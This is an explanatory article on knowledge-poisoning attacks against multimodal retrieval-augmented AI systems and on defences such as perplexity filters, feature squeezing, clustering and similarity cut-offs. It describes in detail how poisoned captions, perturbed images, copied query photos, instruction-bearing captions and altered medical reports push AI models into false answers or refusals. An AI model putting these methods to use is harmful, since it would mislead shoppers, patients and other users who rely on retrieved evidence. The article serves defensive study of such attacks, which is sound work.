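# Defences against knowledge poisoning in retrieval-augmented multimodal models

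## How a multimodal retrieval system works and where false entries get in

In retrieval-augmented generation, an AI model answers a question by first fetching relevant material from an outside collection and then writing its answer from that material. In multimodal systems, the collection holds images as well as text. Developers use the method because a model's own knowledge ends with its training data and has gaps, which the model often fills with plausible errors. *MuRAG* (2022) described one of the first systems to fetch images and text together. *Ask in Any Modality* (Abootorabi, Zobeiri et al., 2025) reviewed more than 100 papers on the subject, with applications from healthcare to fashion.

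In knowledge poisoning, an attacker makes the system give a false answer by adding or editing material in the collection, without changing the model. The attack works because the system uses whatever it retrieves as evidence, and because many collections accept material from people the operator does not know.

### From question to answer

*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks which colours chairs from the brand Branch come in. The shop's assistant fetches evidence from a knowledge base, a collection of images and text. Each item in the knowledge base is called an entry and is usually an image with its caption or other text. Here an entry would be a product photo with its description.

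Before any question arrives, the system computes an embedding for every entry. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or text, so that similar contents lie close together. The system also computes an embedding for the shopper's question, the query. The retriever then ranks the entries by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings pictured as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The k highest-ranked entries, the top-k, go on to the next stage.

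Many systems rank the shortlist a second time. RagVL, presented in *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), does this with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text. The system gives the model the question and one candidate image with its caption, and prompts it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the image is relevant. The candidate's new score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The system keeps the best candidates and can drop any that score below a threshold, which is 0.5 in the simplest version. This step takes far more computing per image than comparing embeddings, so it suits only a short list. Ha and colleagues use the same design to cut five candidates to one or two.

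The last component is the generator, a vision-language model that writes the answer from the query and the retrieved entries. If those entries include the genuine product page, the shopper learns that the chair comes in, for example, black and grey. The generator may also have an answer from its training alone, called its parametric answer, which may differ from the retrieved evidence.

Real systems vary this plan, which changes what an attacker can reach. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In shared-embedding retrieval, the system compares the question directly with the images. In caption-based retrieval, a captioning model first describes every image, the system compares the question with those descriptions, and only the image goes to the generator. A false caption supplied from outside would have no effect on the second design, because the system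 writes its own captions. The query can also be an image. Medical systems like those studied in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compare a patient's scan with stored scans and fetch the reports attached to the closest ones.

### One space for images and text

To compare a written question with a photograph, a retrieval system needs a model that puts both in the same embedding space. The best-known one is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

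Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and computed the similarity of every image in the batch to every text. Only 32,768 of these combinations matched an image with its own text. Training adjusted the encoders to raise the similarity of those combinations and lower that of the more than a billion others. As a result, a photo of an office chair and the words "an office chair" end up close together.

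In this way, CLIP learns which texts tend to accompany which images. It is not trained to judge whether a text is true. A caption that describes the right chair but gets its colour wrong will usually still score well.

The shared space also has a known defect, which *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates in CLIP. Image embeddings and text embeddings form two separate clusters, so a text query is systematically more similar to other texts than to images. For example, a search for Mount Fuji ranks a photo of the mountain below an unrelated sentence praising a paper. When the researchers replaced 99% of the text documents with screenshots of the same words, a standard score of ranking quality fell from 0.22 to 0.02, because the few remaining texts crowded the top of the list. When they replaced all of them, the score rose to 0.36. Where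 every entry has both an image and a caption, this offset affects all entries about equally and should matter little. In a mixed knowledge base, though, an entry that carries text has an advantage over one that is only a picture, even if an attacker has not worded it carefully.

For entries with both parts, a retriever can combine two similarities into a hybrid score. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, write it as

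score = a · sim(query, image) + (1 − a) · sim(query, caption)

where a is a weight between 0 and 1 that the operator sets. Li and colleagues mix the two embeddings first and compare afterwards, which comes to the same thing apart from a rescaling. If the query itself includes a picture, there are four similarities to combine, since the query's image and text can each be compared with the entry's image and text.

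This example uses invented numbers to show the effect a caption can have. The weight a is 0.5, and a rival seller's chair ranks third with an honest caption. The seller then rewrites the caption to repeat the shopper's question and add that Branch chairs come only in white, but leaves the photo unchanged.

| Entry (invented figures) | sim(query, image) | sim(query, caption) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
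| Branch's own product page | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A customer's photo of the chair | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Rival's chair, original caption | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Rival's chair, rewritten caption | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The new caption alone moves the rival's entry from third place to first. The entry had trailed the genuine page by 0.12, and because the caption counts for half the score, the caption's similarity had to rise by more than 0.24. Giving images more weight makes this harder. At a = 0.8, the genuine page scores 0.38 and the rewritten entry about 0.37, so the rewritten entry comes second and reaches the generator only if the system passes on at least two entries. But the heavier image weight helps a different attacker, one who can submit a perturbed image, meaning an image with small pixel changes computed to move its embedding towards chosen queries.

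When Edemacu and Shokri planted one false caption per question in a CLIP-based system, the share of questions for which the system ranked the right image first fell from 96.5% to 57.4%.

### Two conditions that a poisoned entry must meet

A poisoned entry is one that an attacker has added or edited in order to change the system's answers. Getting it into the knowledge base is not enough. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, set out two further requirements. The retrieval condition is that the poisoned entry must be more similar to the query than the genuine entries are:

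sim(query, poisoned entry) > sim(query, genuine entry), for every genuine entry

This is stricter than an attacker strictly needs. If the system passes on three entries, beating the third-ranked genuine entry will do. The generation condition is that the generator, given the query and the poisoned entry alone, must write the attacker's answer:

generator(query, poisoned entry) = attacker's answer

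Experiments show that a false entry can be retrieved without misleading the generator, and that an entry capable of misleading it may rarely be retrieved. Liu and colleagues wrote misleading image-text pairs and added them to a knowledge base without tuning them for retrieval. On one dataset, the retrieval success rate was 1% and accuracy stayed at 94%, because the generator hardly ever received the false content, persuasive as it was. When they added the shopper's version of the question to the text and matched the image to the one in the query, retrieval success rose to between 97% and 100%.

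Ha and colleagues report the opposite case. In one set-up, their poisoned entry reached the generator for 99.8% of questions, yet the generator gave the attacker's answer to only 23%. They attribute this to the second retrieved entry, which was often genuine and gave the generator a chance to recover. That is probably part of the explanation, but the generator answered only 26% of these questions correctly before any attack, so it may sometimes have missed the attacker's answer because it follows retrieved evidence poorly, whether true or false.

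The chance that an attack succeeds on a single query is the chance that the poisoned entry is retrieved multiplied by the chance that it then changes the answer. If those are 80% and 75%, the attack succeeds 60% of the time, and a defence that halves either figure halves the success rate. Defences therefore act at different points in the system. To make retrieval less likely, an operator can filter out suspicious entries before or after storing them, reword the query or clean the images to break a finely tuned match, or train the retriever to rank poisoned entries lower. After retrieval, other defences compare the top-k entries with one another, choose which evidence to trust, or check where an entry came from and whether it is true.

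Any defence that removes or distrusts entries will sometimes do so to good ones, which makes the system's answers worse when there is no attack. An attacker who knows the defence can also design entries to pass it, which is called an adaptive attack.

### Who can put entries in, and what they know

Most of the ways to get an entry into a knowledge base are ordinary forms of publishing. Sellers write product listings, staff or crowdsourced contributors caption images in news archives, and contributors add descriptions to scientific image databases and open datasets. Edemacu and Shokri identify these as places where someone may control the images while the text fields stay open. Other operators scrape the web or copy from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, so anyone who can publish on those sites can supply entries. Moderation helps on some of these sites. Liu and colleagues expect a strictly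 moderated site to catch a picture that plainly does not fit its description, so they built a second version of their attack in which the image and text match.

A poisoned entry stays in the knowledge base after it is added. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that poisoning happens before retrieval, so one insertion can affect many later queries and sessions. Liu and colleagues added only five pairs per targeted question to a knowledge base of 481,782 pairs, about one in 96,000, which is too few for an operator to notice from the volume of uploads.

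Published attacks differ a good deal in what they let the attacker do, so a defence that works against one attacker may be useless against another.

| Work | What the attacker can change | Knows the retriever? | Knows the queries? | Poisoned entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Adds image-text pairs | Tested both ways | Yes | 5 per query |
| Ha and colleagues | Adds image-text pairs, cannot alter existing ones | Tested both ways | Yes | 1 per query, or 1 to 5 for all queries |
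| Edemacu and Shokri | Writes or edits captions, leaves images alone | No | Yes | 1 per query |
| Liang and colleagues | Supplies images, no control over text | No | Yes | 1 per query |
| Yang and colleagues | Adds altered scans with altered reports | Tested both ways | No | 40 in all |

An attacker who knows the retriever can poison a system much more effectively, because they can compute exactly which pixel changes bring an image closer to a query. In one of Ha and colleagues' set-ups, poisoned entries reached the generator for 36.0% of questions when the attacker did not know the retriever and 88.8% when the attacker did. The system gave the attacker's answer 22.4% and 56.8% of the time, respectively. This advantage disappears in systems where the query includes a photo, because an attacker who knows the query can attach the same photo to a false text. Liu and colleagues reached 100% retrieval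 success this way without any access to the retriever.

Four of the five works assume the attacker knows the queries in advance. Yang and colleagues call this unrealistic and say that such attacks get much weaker when the assumption fails. Their attacker has only a sample of the knowledge base, sorts the sampled scans into 40 clusters, and aims one perturbed image at the centre of each. This works because chest X-rays look so alike that a new patient's scan will probably fall near one of the centres. The criticism seems right for medicine, since nobody can foresee the next patient's scan. It is weaker for shopping or news, where people ask the same few questions about a product or event and a motivated attacker can guess most of them.

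### How researchers measure attacks, and on what data

Poison retrieval is the rate at which poisoned entries reach the top-k. The attack success rate is the share of targeted queries on which the attacker gets the intended result, and it means little without knowing whether it was measured at retrieval or in the answer. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when nothing has been poisoned, and a fall in it shows how much a defence harms normal performance. A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless entries it flags.

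Papers use similar names for success rates that measure different things. Liu and colleagues report a success rate "for generation" that counts answers after real retrieval from the poisoned knowledge base. Liang and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a test in which they give the poisoned image directly to the generator. They report the end-to-end rate separately, and for their attack it was between 40% and 65% in knowledge bases of 30,000 entries. The criteria for success also differ. Liu and colleagues let another language model decide whether an answer matches the attacker's, while Edemacu and Shokri count a success when the answer appears word for word in the planted caption. In one of Edemacu and Shokri's set-ups, 50% of answers counted as successes although the planted caption was retrieved for only 40% of questions, which suggests that some short answers matched a caption by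 chance.

The choice of questions matters too. Ha and colleagues kept only questions that two models had got wrong without retrieval, 125 out of 229 on one dataset. On such questions, the generator has no correct parametric answer to counter the false evidence. Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of question. Even when the generator could answer correctly without retrieval, a poisoned image still produced the attacker's answer more than 60% of the time on average, so a generator's own knowledge offers some protection at best.

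Four datasets supply most of the questions and knowledge bases:

- *MultiModalQA* (2021), usually written MultimodalQA, has 29,918 questions over text, tables and images from Wikipedia, of which poisoning tests use about 230 that need a single image.
- Chang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *WebQA*, collected questions that need one or two images or text passages, with pictures from Wikimedia Commons and descriptions from Wikipedia.
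- InfoSeek, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, has questions about a pictured thing whose answer is not in the picture, such as the year in which a photographed church was built.
- OVEN, from *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* (2023), pairs a picture and a question with the one Wikipedia entity, out of some six million, that answers it.

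In the poisoning tests on MultimodalQA and WebQA, the query is text alone, so the attacker has to match a picture to words. On InfoSeek and OVEN, the query includes a photo that the attacker can copy, which partly explains the higher success rates. Liu and colleagues used 50 questions from each of these two datasets, so a single question changes the success rate by two percentage points.

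## What poisoned entries look like and what traces they leave

To stop poisoned entries, a defence needs something that distinguishes them from genuine ones. A poisoned entry's text may be odd, for example because it repeats a likely question word for word. Its image may have altered pixels or may not match its caption. The entry may also be more similar to a query than genuine entries usually are, duplicate another entry, or contradict other evidence on the same subject. The traces an attack leaves depend mostly on what the attacker can change.

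All the attacks described here poison the knowledge base. HV-Attack (2025) and similar methods are a different problem because they alter the image the user submits and leave the entries clean.

### False text attached to an image

The most direct attack is to invent a whole entry. For each question, Ha and colleagues wrote a caption supporting a wrong answer and used an image generator to make a matching picture. For the shopper who asks about Branch chairs, the entry might show a white chair, captioned as available only in white. The text is fluent and matches the image. The entry contradicts the genuine product page, but this helps only if the system checks both.

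When the attacker knows the retriever and perturbs the image, the image's high similarity to the query is a further trace. Ha and colleagues' perturbed images were 31% to 41% more similar to the query than the genuine ones. This version of the attack reached 56.8% success on MultimodalQA but was weaker on WebQA. A defender could measure the extra similarity only once somebody asks the question, so an earlier scan of the stored entries may find nothing unusual.

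Ha and colleagues also made a single entry that ranks high for every question, in order to ruin answers in general. In the worst case, one such entry reduced accuracy to zero. No caption can be relevant to every question, so the entry's text is out of place almost wherever it is retrieved. An operator who logs retrievals would also see the same entry at the top of the list for unrelated questions. The attack that plants one false answer leaves no such pattern, because its entry is retrieved only when someone asks the targeted question.

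When Liu and colleagues copied the query's photo and question into their five poisoned entries, the system gave the attacker's answer to 98% of questions on InfoSeek and 94% on OVEN, averaged over their tests. The copied photo is unaltered, so inspecting it reveals nothing. But its similarity to the query's photo is exactly 1, which a clean entry would reach only if it happened to contain the same file. The five entries also share one picture, which may not match their text.

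Their second version, built to pass moderation, starts from an image that fits the false text and perturbs it to bring its embedding close to that of the query's photo. Hiding the mismatch lowered average success by eight percentage points, to 90% on InfoSeek and 86% on OVEN. It also introduced altered pixels, which the first version did not have.

These rates are much higher than those of Ha and colleagues, probably in part because of the number of entries. Five poisoned entries can fill every place in a short top-k. The generator then never receives the genuine evidence that contradicts them, although that evidence is still in the knowledge base.

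The attack in *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) needed only one poisoned entry per target query. The paper also extended the attack to whole classes, so that one entry could affect questions about many different photos of the same kind of thing. An operator cannot protect against this version by watching a few sensitive questions. The entry's weak point is its text, which Liang and colleagues say contains instructions to the generator that look quite unlike an ordinary caption. A text checker they tried blocked every sample.

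The text also accounts for most of the success of attacks of this type. *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a setting where the attacker can supply a copied or closely related image but the system writes the caption, and the attack success rate fell to 2.3%. An image that matches the query gets the entry retrieved, but it rarely misleads the model when the caption is accurate.

### False captions on untouched images

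An attacker who can edit captions but not images has fewer options but leaves fewer traces. Edemacu and Shokri drafted several false captions for each image and discarded those that were too far from the image in the embedding space. From the rest, they chose the caption most similar to the question. On MultimodalQA, the similarity scores between images and their false captions overlapped almost completely with the scores for the genuine captions.

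A false detail, such as the wrong colour for a chair, hardly changes a caption's embedding. So measuring how well a caption matches its image catches captions about the wrong subject far more reliably than false statements about what the image does show.

The attack's highest success rate, 91%, came from a single combination, with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the generator. Before any attack, this retriever ranked the right image first for only 15% of the MultimodalQA questions, so the false caption had almost no competition. The success rates with the other three retrievers, 37% to 53%, are a better guide to what a working system would face, because those retrievers found the right image for 69% to 98% of questions.

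On WebQA, where the system passes two entries to the generator, success rates with the same three retrievers were higher, at 52% to 67%. Answers that matched the planted caption by chance may inflate these figures, since with SigLIP about 25% of answers counted as successes although the poisoned caption reached the generator for only 11% of questions. The attack still clearly works, because accuracy with CLIP as retriever and LLaVA as generator fell from 38% to 8%.

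This attack leaves a duplicate if the attacker adds a new entry rather than overwriting the existing caption. In Edemacu and Shokri's test, the genuine entry seems to have stayed in the knowledge base next to the poisoned one, so that the same photo was present twice with conflicting captions. With CLIP on MultimodalQA, one of these two entries came first for nearly every question. If the attacker overwrites the true caption, only a record of earlier versions or evidence from another source would show the change.

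### Realistic edits with no false text

All the attacks so far depend on false or manipulative text, which has no effect in caption-based retrieval. Liang and colleagues designed their attack to work in that setting too. They took a genuine picture that answers the question and had an image-editing model change the detail the answer depends on. If the question is how many toes a rooster has, the edited picture would show a foot with the wrong number.

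A captioning model asked to describe this picture will mention a rooster and perhaps a farmyard. The prompt doesn't call for a toe count, so the caption is true and a fact-checker will find no error in it. The question, however, directs the generator to the foot. Liang and colleagues found that one model's attention covered the whole scene in a rooster photo when it was prompted for a caption, but focused on the feet when it was asked about toes.

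The edit also hardly changes how the system ranks the image. In a sample of 180 pairs of original and edited images, the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the automatic captions was below 0.2 for 88% of pairs, and the distance between the images was below 0.2 for 99%. In knowledge bases of 30,000 entries, the poisoned image ranked first for 57% to 88% of questions, depending on the models and the dataset. It ranked first because it is a relevant picture, so its similarity to the query is a poor warning sign.

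Some facts are easier to falsify with an edited image than others. When generators received the poisoned image directly, they gave the false answer 87% of the time for colour changes, 83% for object replacements, and between 54% and 59% for changes to counts, shapes, layouts and scenes. Image edits cannot falsify some facts at all. For example, no edit to a photo of a church can show that it was built in a different year. Of the 1,000 InfoSeek questions that Ju and colleagues used, 801 were about facts of this kind.

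Liang and colleagues' end-to-end success rate of 40% to 65% is probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice. They placed the poisoned images among everyday photos from two other datasets, so a poisoned image seldom had to compete with a genuine picture of the same subject. They also counted only edits that a checking model had accepted, about 73% of those they tried. The lack of competing pictures matters more, because an attacker can try again after a failed edit. In a knowledge base that contains the original photo, the poisoned one would be a near-copy that differs from it in exactly one place.

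### True entries that push out the evidence

In the attack by Ju and colleagues, the attacker takes photos unrelated to the question and perturbs them until the retriever ranks them near the top. The system then captions the photos itself, and the captions are correct, so the poisoned entries contain no false statement in text or picture. They do damage by displacing genuine evidence. In one example, the generator correctly named a grape species, *Vitis labrusca*, from the genuine evidence, but answered "Unknown" after irrelevant entries replaced that evidence.

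The tests used the full InfoSeek knowledge base and retrieved three entries per question. The attack succeeded 77.6% of the time when the attacker made three poisoned images for each question, and 51.6% of the time when the attacker used 75 images against 740 questions in 25 categories. Both figures are averages over three retrievers and four generators.

Ju and colleagues' success rates are not comparable with the 98% that Liu and colleagues measured on the same dataset, because Ju and colleagues counted only questions that the generator got wrong without retrieval and right with clean retrieval, and they treated any wrong answer after poisoning as a success. The effect on all questions is easier to interpret. In the version of the attack aimed at single questions, average accuracy was 17.4% without retrieval, 30.4% with clean retrieval and about 17.2% after poisoning. On average, the attack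 cancelled the benefit of having a knowledge base.

When SigLIP compared only images, the attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one poisoned image and 95.2% with three, even though at least one poisoned image reached the top three for every question in both cases. A single poisoned image left two places for other evidence, and the generator usually found the right answer. To succeed reliably, this attacker has to place several unrelated images close to the same query, and such a group is itself suspicious.

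A person looking at one of these entries sees a photo and a matching caption. The retriever's own encoder would probably score the two as less similar than before the attack, because the perturbation has moved the image's embedding towards a question about something else while the caption still describes what the photo shows. This follows from how the attack works, but Ju and colleagues instead tested whether the captioning model still wrote the same caption after the perturbation. When one model did both the retrieving and the captioning, only 0.4% to 1.8% of captions stayed the same. After the researchers made preserving the caption part of the attack, 73% to 79% did.

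This attack requires detailed access, including to the internals of the retriever's image encoder and, to preserve captions, the internals of the captioning model. Images made for one retriever ranked in another's top three results for only 3% of questions. An operator who uses a private or modified retriever is therefore much less exposed to this attack than to false captions or realistic edits, which don't require such knowledge.

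### Medical entries made without knowing the queries

Yang and colleagues aim perturbed scans at cluster centres and also alter the attached reports. A medically trained generator may correct a gross error in a retrieved report, so they make changes that a doctor could plausibly have written. For example, a finding described as "acute" becomes "chronic", viral pneumonia becomes pulmonary oedema, or a recommendation for an immediate scan becomes one for a follow-up in six months.

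A text filter will find very little evidence of poisoning in these reports. They still fit the scan, because the attacker chooses a diagnosis that looks similar on an image. They may contradict the reports of similar scans, but this is weak evidence of poisoning, since patients with similar scans often have different diagnoses. In other fields, disagreement between two entries about the same thing is a better sign that one of them is wrong.

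Poisoned entries making up less than 1% of the knowledge base had a modest measured effect, lowering performance across all tasks by 8.78% on average. This figure measures the loss in task scores, so it doesn't show how often the system repeated the false content. With CLIP as the retriever, GPT-4o's score in classifying images of colon tissue fell from 93% to 78%, on a scale where 0 is random guessing. On multiple-choice questions about one set of chest X-rays, it fell only from 90% to 87%. The clean scores are averages over several retrievers, so a three-point drop means little.

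The average is low mainly because the system retrieved no poisoned entry for many queries. When it retrieved one for a tissue image, GPT-4o's score fell to 0. An attacker could reach more queries by adding more entries, and the retrieval success rate approached 100% when poisoned entries made up 8% of the total. But 8% of a hospital's archive is a large number of records, and that many false ones would be much harder to add unnoticed.

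When Yang and colleagues restored the true reports but kept the perturbed scans, performance recovered. This seems to conflict with Ju and colleagues' finding that true captions can do harm. The results probably differ because chest X-rays resemble one another, so a true report on a different patient is still fairly useful evidence, whereas a correct caption of an unrelated photo gives the generator no useful information.

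### A single poisoned page

Visual document retrieval systems store each page of a document as a screenshot and search the screenshots with a text question. This preserves charts and layout that plain text would lose, but leaves entries without a separate caption. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, added one perturbed page to a collection of 1,000. The same pixel changes had to bring the page to the top of the ranking and make the generator write an answer chosen by the attacker.

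When the attacker knew both models and targeted one question, the CLIP retriever ranked the poisoned page first in all five runs. ColPali and GME, two newer retrievers suited to documents, ranked it first in two to four of the five runs and in the top five in at least four. The researchers scored answers by their similarity to the attacker's text, where 1 is a verbatim match, so there is no success rate to compare with those of the other attacks. When given only the poisoned page, the generators averaged between 0.55 and 1.00. The retrievers never returned the page for unrelated questions, so routine testing with other questions would not reveal it.

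Shereen and colleagues also made pages designed to block the system from answering any question. CLIP ranked such a page first for 90% to 98% of questions the attacker had not used to make it, and the generators then replied with a refusal that almost exactly matched the attacker's wording. ColPali and GME never ranked one first. The researchers link this difference to the gap between image and text embeddings, which is clear in CLIP and small in the two newer models. When all the questions lie together in a region with no images, one image moved towards them can rank above every genuine page.

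CLIP was also a poor document retriever before the attack. It ranked the right page first for 21% of questions, against 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. As with SigLIP and the false captions, the worst result comes from a system that hardly worked. But weak retrievers are not always the easiest to attack. Of the three retrievers Ju and colleagues tested, UniIR had the highest clean accuracy when the attacker aimed at single questions, and it was also the easiest to attack.

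When the attacker did not know the models, pages whose pixels had been optimised for other models were never retrieved. Pages that commercial image generators produced on request did better. Those from Gemini ranked first in three to five runs out of five but rarely led to the intended answer, while those from GPT-5 led to answers closer to the intended one but ranked first in only one or two runs. Shereen and colleagues attribute the generated pages' partial success to their readable text. A system that extracts this text could check it like any other text, which is impossible when the message is hidden in small pixel changes.

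### The traces side by side

The table shows the traces of each attack in the form its authors tested. Some cells are inferences from how the attack works, and an attacker who knows the defence may be able to remove a trace, though the attack would then succeed less often. Contradiction with other evidence is the most common trace, but it is useful only if genuine evidence exists and the system checks entries against it. Entries that only displace evidence or block answers contradict nothing, so a defence would have to detect that they are irrelevant to the question.

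| Attack | Odd text | Altered pixels | Image-caption mismatch | Unusual similarity | Duplicates | Contradiction with other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, false pair for one question | No | Generated image, perturbed if the retriever is known | No | Yes, if perturbed | No | Yes |
| Ha and colleagues, one entry for all questions | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes, to unrelated questions | No | Mostly irrelevant |
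| Liu and colleagues, copied photo | Includes the question | No | Often | Yes, exact match with the query's photo | Yes, same photo five times | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, perturbed image | Includes the question | Yes | No | Yes | Several entries on one question | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, instructions | Likely | Likely | Yes | No | Depends on the instruction |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Little | No | No | Caption close to the question | Same photo twice, unless the caption is overwritten | Yes |
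| Liang and colleagues | No | Yes, a realistic local edit | No | No | Near-copy, if the original is present | Yes, in one detail |
| Ju and colleagues | No | Yes | Not to a reader, probably in the embeddings | Yes | No, but several entries near one query | No, irrelevant |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Yes | Little | Close to many scans | No | Weak |
| Shereen and colleagues, page for one question | No | Yes | No separate caption | Yes | No | Yes |
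| Shereen and colleagues, page for all questions | No | Yes | No separate caption | Yes with CLIP, to unrelated questions | No | No, blocks the answer |

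## Filtering out entries that look abnormal or whose image and caption disagree

A filter removes suspicious entries before they can affect an answer. An operator can run it over the whole knowledge base, usually as new entries arrive, or only over the few entries the retriever has just returned. The filters described here all score each entry, for example by how well its caption matches its image, and flag it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

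To set the threshold, the operator scores a sample of clean entries and decides how many of them the filter may wrongly flag. Suppose the sample has 1,000 entries, low scores are suspicious, and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 5%. The threshold then goes just above the 50th lowest score. An operator who wants no false positives in the sample could set the threshold at the lowest clean score, but the filter would then miss every poisoned entry that scores higher.

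A filter is useful only if it flags poisoned entries more often than clean ones. If it flags 5% of each, the operator could do as well by deleting 5% of entries at random.

### Odd text and altered pixels

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

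perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The garbled strings that some attacks on text systems use have higher perplexity than ordinary sentences, so the filter flags any text above a threshold.

Most poisoned captions come from language models and are fluent. Edemacu and Shokri told GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, to write captions that sound "factual, neutral, and authoritative". Even the caption that Ha and colleagues attached to their entries for all questions is in plain English, although its content is unusual for a caption. It states that the image is always relevant and includes an instruction to answer "Yes". A filter for particular phrases would not help much either, because five other captions that only asserted relevance did about as much damage.

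Feature squeezing looks for perturbed images by comparing a model's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy that has fewer colour levels or a slight blur. Simplifying a genuine photo preserves its content but may remove an attacker's small pixel changes, so a large difference between the outputs suggests tampering. The method can't detect an attack that leaves no such changes, as when the attacker copies a photo, edits only the caption or generates a new image.

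Perturbations made for retrieval can also survive simplification. Ju and colleagues took 100 queries on which their attack had succeeded and processed the poisoned images in four ways. After JPEG compression, at least one poisoned image still reached the top three for 98 queries, and the attack still produced a wrong answer for 93. The figures were 97 and 95 after a slight blur, 98 and 96 after trimming 3% off the edges, and 79 and 74 after shrinking the images to 90% and enlarging them again. The experiment did not test feature squeezing, but an image that keeps its rank after a blur has probably kept much the same embedding, which would leave a detector little to measure. Resizing had the most effect, so it may be a better way to simplify the images.

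Ha and colleagues tested both methods on MultimodalQA against four versions of their attack, using the highest and the average score on clean data as thresholds for each method. They then built two more detectors, with thresholds set to give a 5% false positive rate. The combined detector flags an entry if its text has high perplexity or if feature squeezing finds a perturbation, and the other checks image-caption similarity. The table shows the share of entries flagged, with ranges covering three retrieval set-ups.

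| Detector and threshold | Clean data | False pair for one question, retriever unknown | False pair for one question, retriever known | Five entries for all questions | One entry for all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, highest clean score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity, average clean score | 31.2–32.8% | 31.2–32.8% | 29.6–32.8% | 25.6–31.2% | 24.0–24.8% |
| Feature squeezing, highest clean score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
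| Feature squeezing, average clean score | 44.0–45.6% | 44.0–45.6% | 40.0–43.2% | 42.4–49.6% | 49.0–51.0% |
| Text and image combined | 5% | 10.4% | 7.2% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Image-caption similarity | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the average as the threshold, the detectors flagged between a quarter and a half of everything, whether clean or poisoned. The researchers measured the perplexity of the system's answers, not of the stored captions, so the results show that the false answers were as fluent as the true ones but provide little evidence about filtering the knowledge base.

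The combined detector flagged the two attacks that target all questions at rates of 3.2% and 4.0%, less often than it flagged clean data. Its best result, 10.4%, is 13 of the 125 test questions, where random flagging would produce about six. This is probably a small but real effect. The 7.2% result is nine questions and could be chance. The researchers' description leaves unclear whether the 5% false positive rate applies to the combined detector or to its text and image parts separately. If it applies to each part, the combined detector would flag almost 10% of clean data, and even the best result would disappear.

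The last two percentages also cannot be shares of poisoned entries, because those attacks used only five entries and one entry respectively, and each entry is either flagged or not. They match four and five questions out of 125, so the detector seems to have scored something that varied with the question, perhaps the answer. Its results may therefore not carry over to scanning stored entries.

### Outliers and similarity cut-offs

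Other filters use an entry's position in the embedding space. Some group all the entries into clusters before any query arrives, then remove sparse clusters, whose members are unlike everything else, and very dense ones, which may consist of near-copies. Others compare the entries retrieved for a query and drop any that are unlike the rest.

Similarity cut-offs remove entries whose similarity to the query is below a lower limit, because they are barely relevant, or above an upper limit, on the theory that only an attacker would achieve such a good match.

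Yang and colleagues tested all of these, along with filters based on image-text similarity and the perplexity of the stored reports, on the IU-XRay set of chest X-rays with CLIP as the retriever. The table shows the attack success rate at retrieval, which is the share of queries for which at least one poisoned entry ranked in the top one, three or five.

| Filter | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
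| None | 32.6% | 60.7% | 75.9% |
| Image clustering | 30.9% | 57.9% | 72.9% |
| Text clustering | 33.3% | 61.8% | 75.9% |
| Image-text similarity | 29.9% | 50.8% | 57.9% |
| Perplexity | 30.7% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Outliers among retrieved entries | 29.6% | 62.4% | 74.1% |
| High cut-off | 25.2% | 58.9% | 70.4% |
| Low cut-off | 32.6% | 58.9% | 73.2% |

Clustering did little because this attack aims each scan at the centre of a cluster, where it looks like a typical member. The low cut-off made no difference to the top result, as expected when the attacker has raised the similarity. A few filters slightly increased the attack's success. This may be noise, but it can also happen when a filter removes clean entries that would have competed with the poisoned ones.

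Yang and colleagues understate the effect of the image-text check when they conclude that their attack withstands every filter. The check cut success in the top five by almost a quarter. At the top rank, however, success fell only from 32.6% to 29.9%, and the researchers measured the harm to medical answers with a single retrieved entry. The high cut-off, by contrast, had its largest effect at the top rank. The researchers report no false positive rates, so either filter may have reduced success partly by discarding many genuine scans.

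A high cut-off is more likely to catch poisoned entries that are much more similar to the query than genuine ones. The perturbed images of Ha and colleagues were at least 31% more similar to the query than the genuine ones, which a cut-off might detect, although they did not test one. In *DSPrompt*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured a much smaller difference for the version of Zhang and colleagues' attack that targets whole classes. The average similarity to the query was 0.68 for poisoned entries and 0.67 for clean ones, and the two sets of scores almost coincided. The poisoned entry still ranked first for 82% of queries. An attacker who expects a high cut-off can aim for a similarly small difference by perturbing an image only until it is more similar to the query than the genuine entries are.

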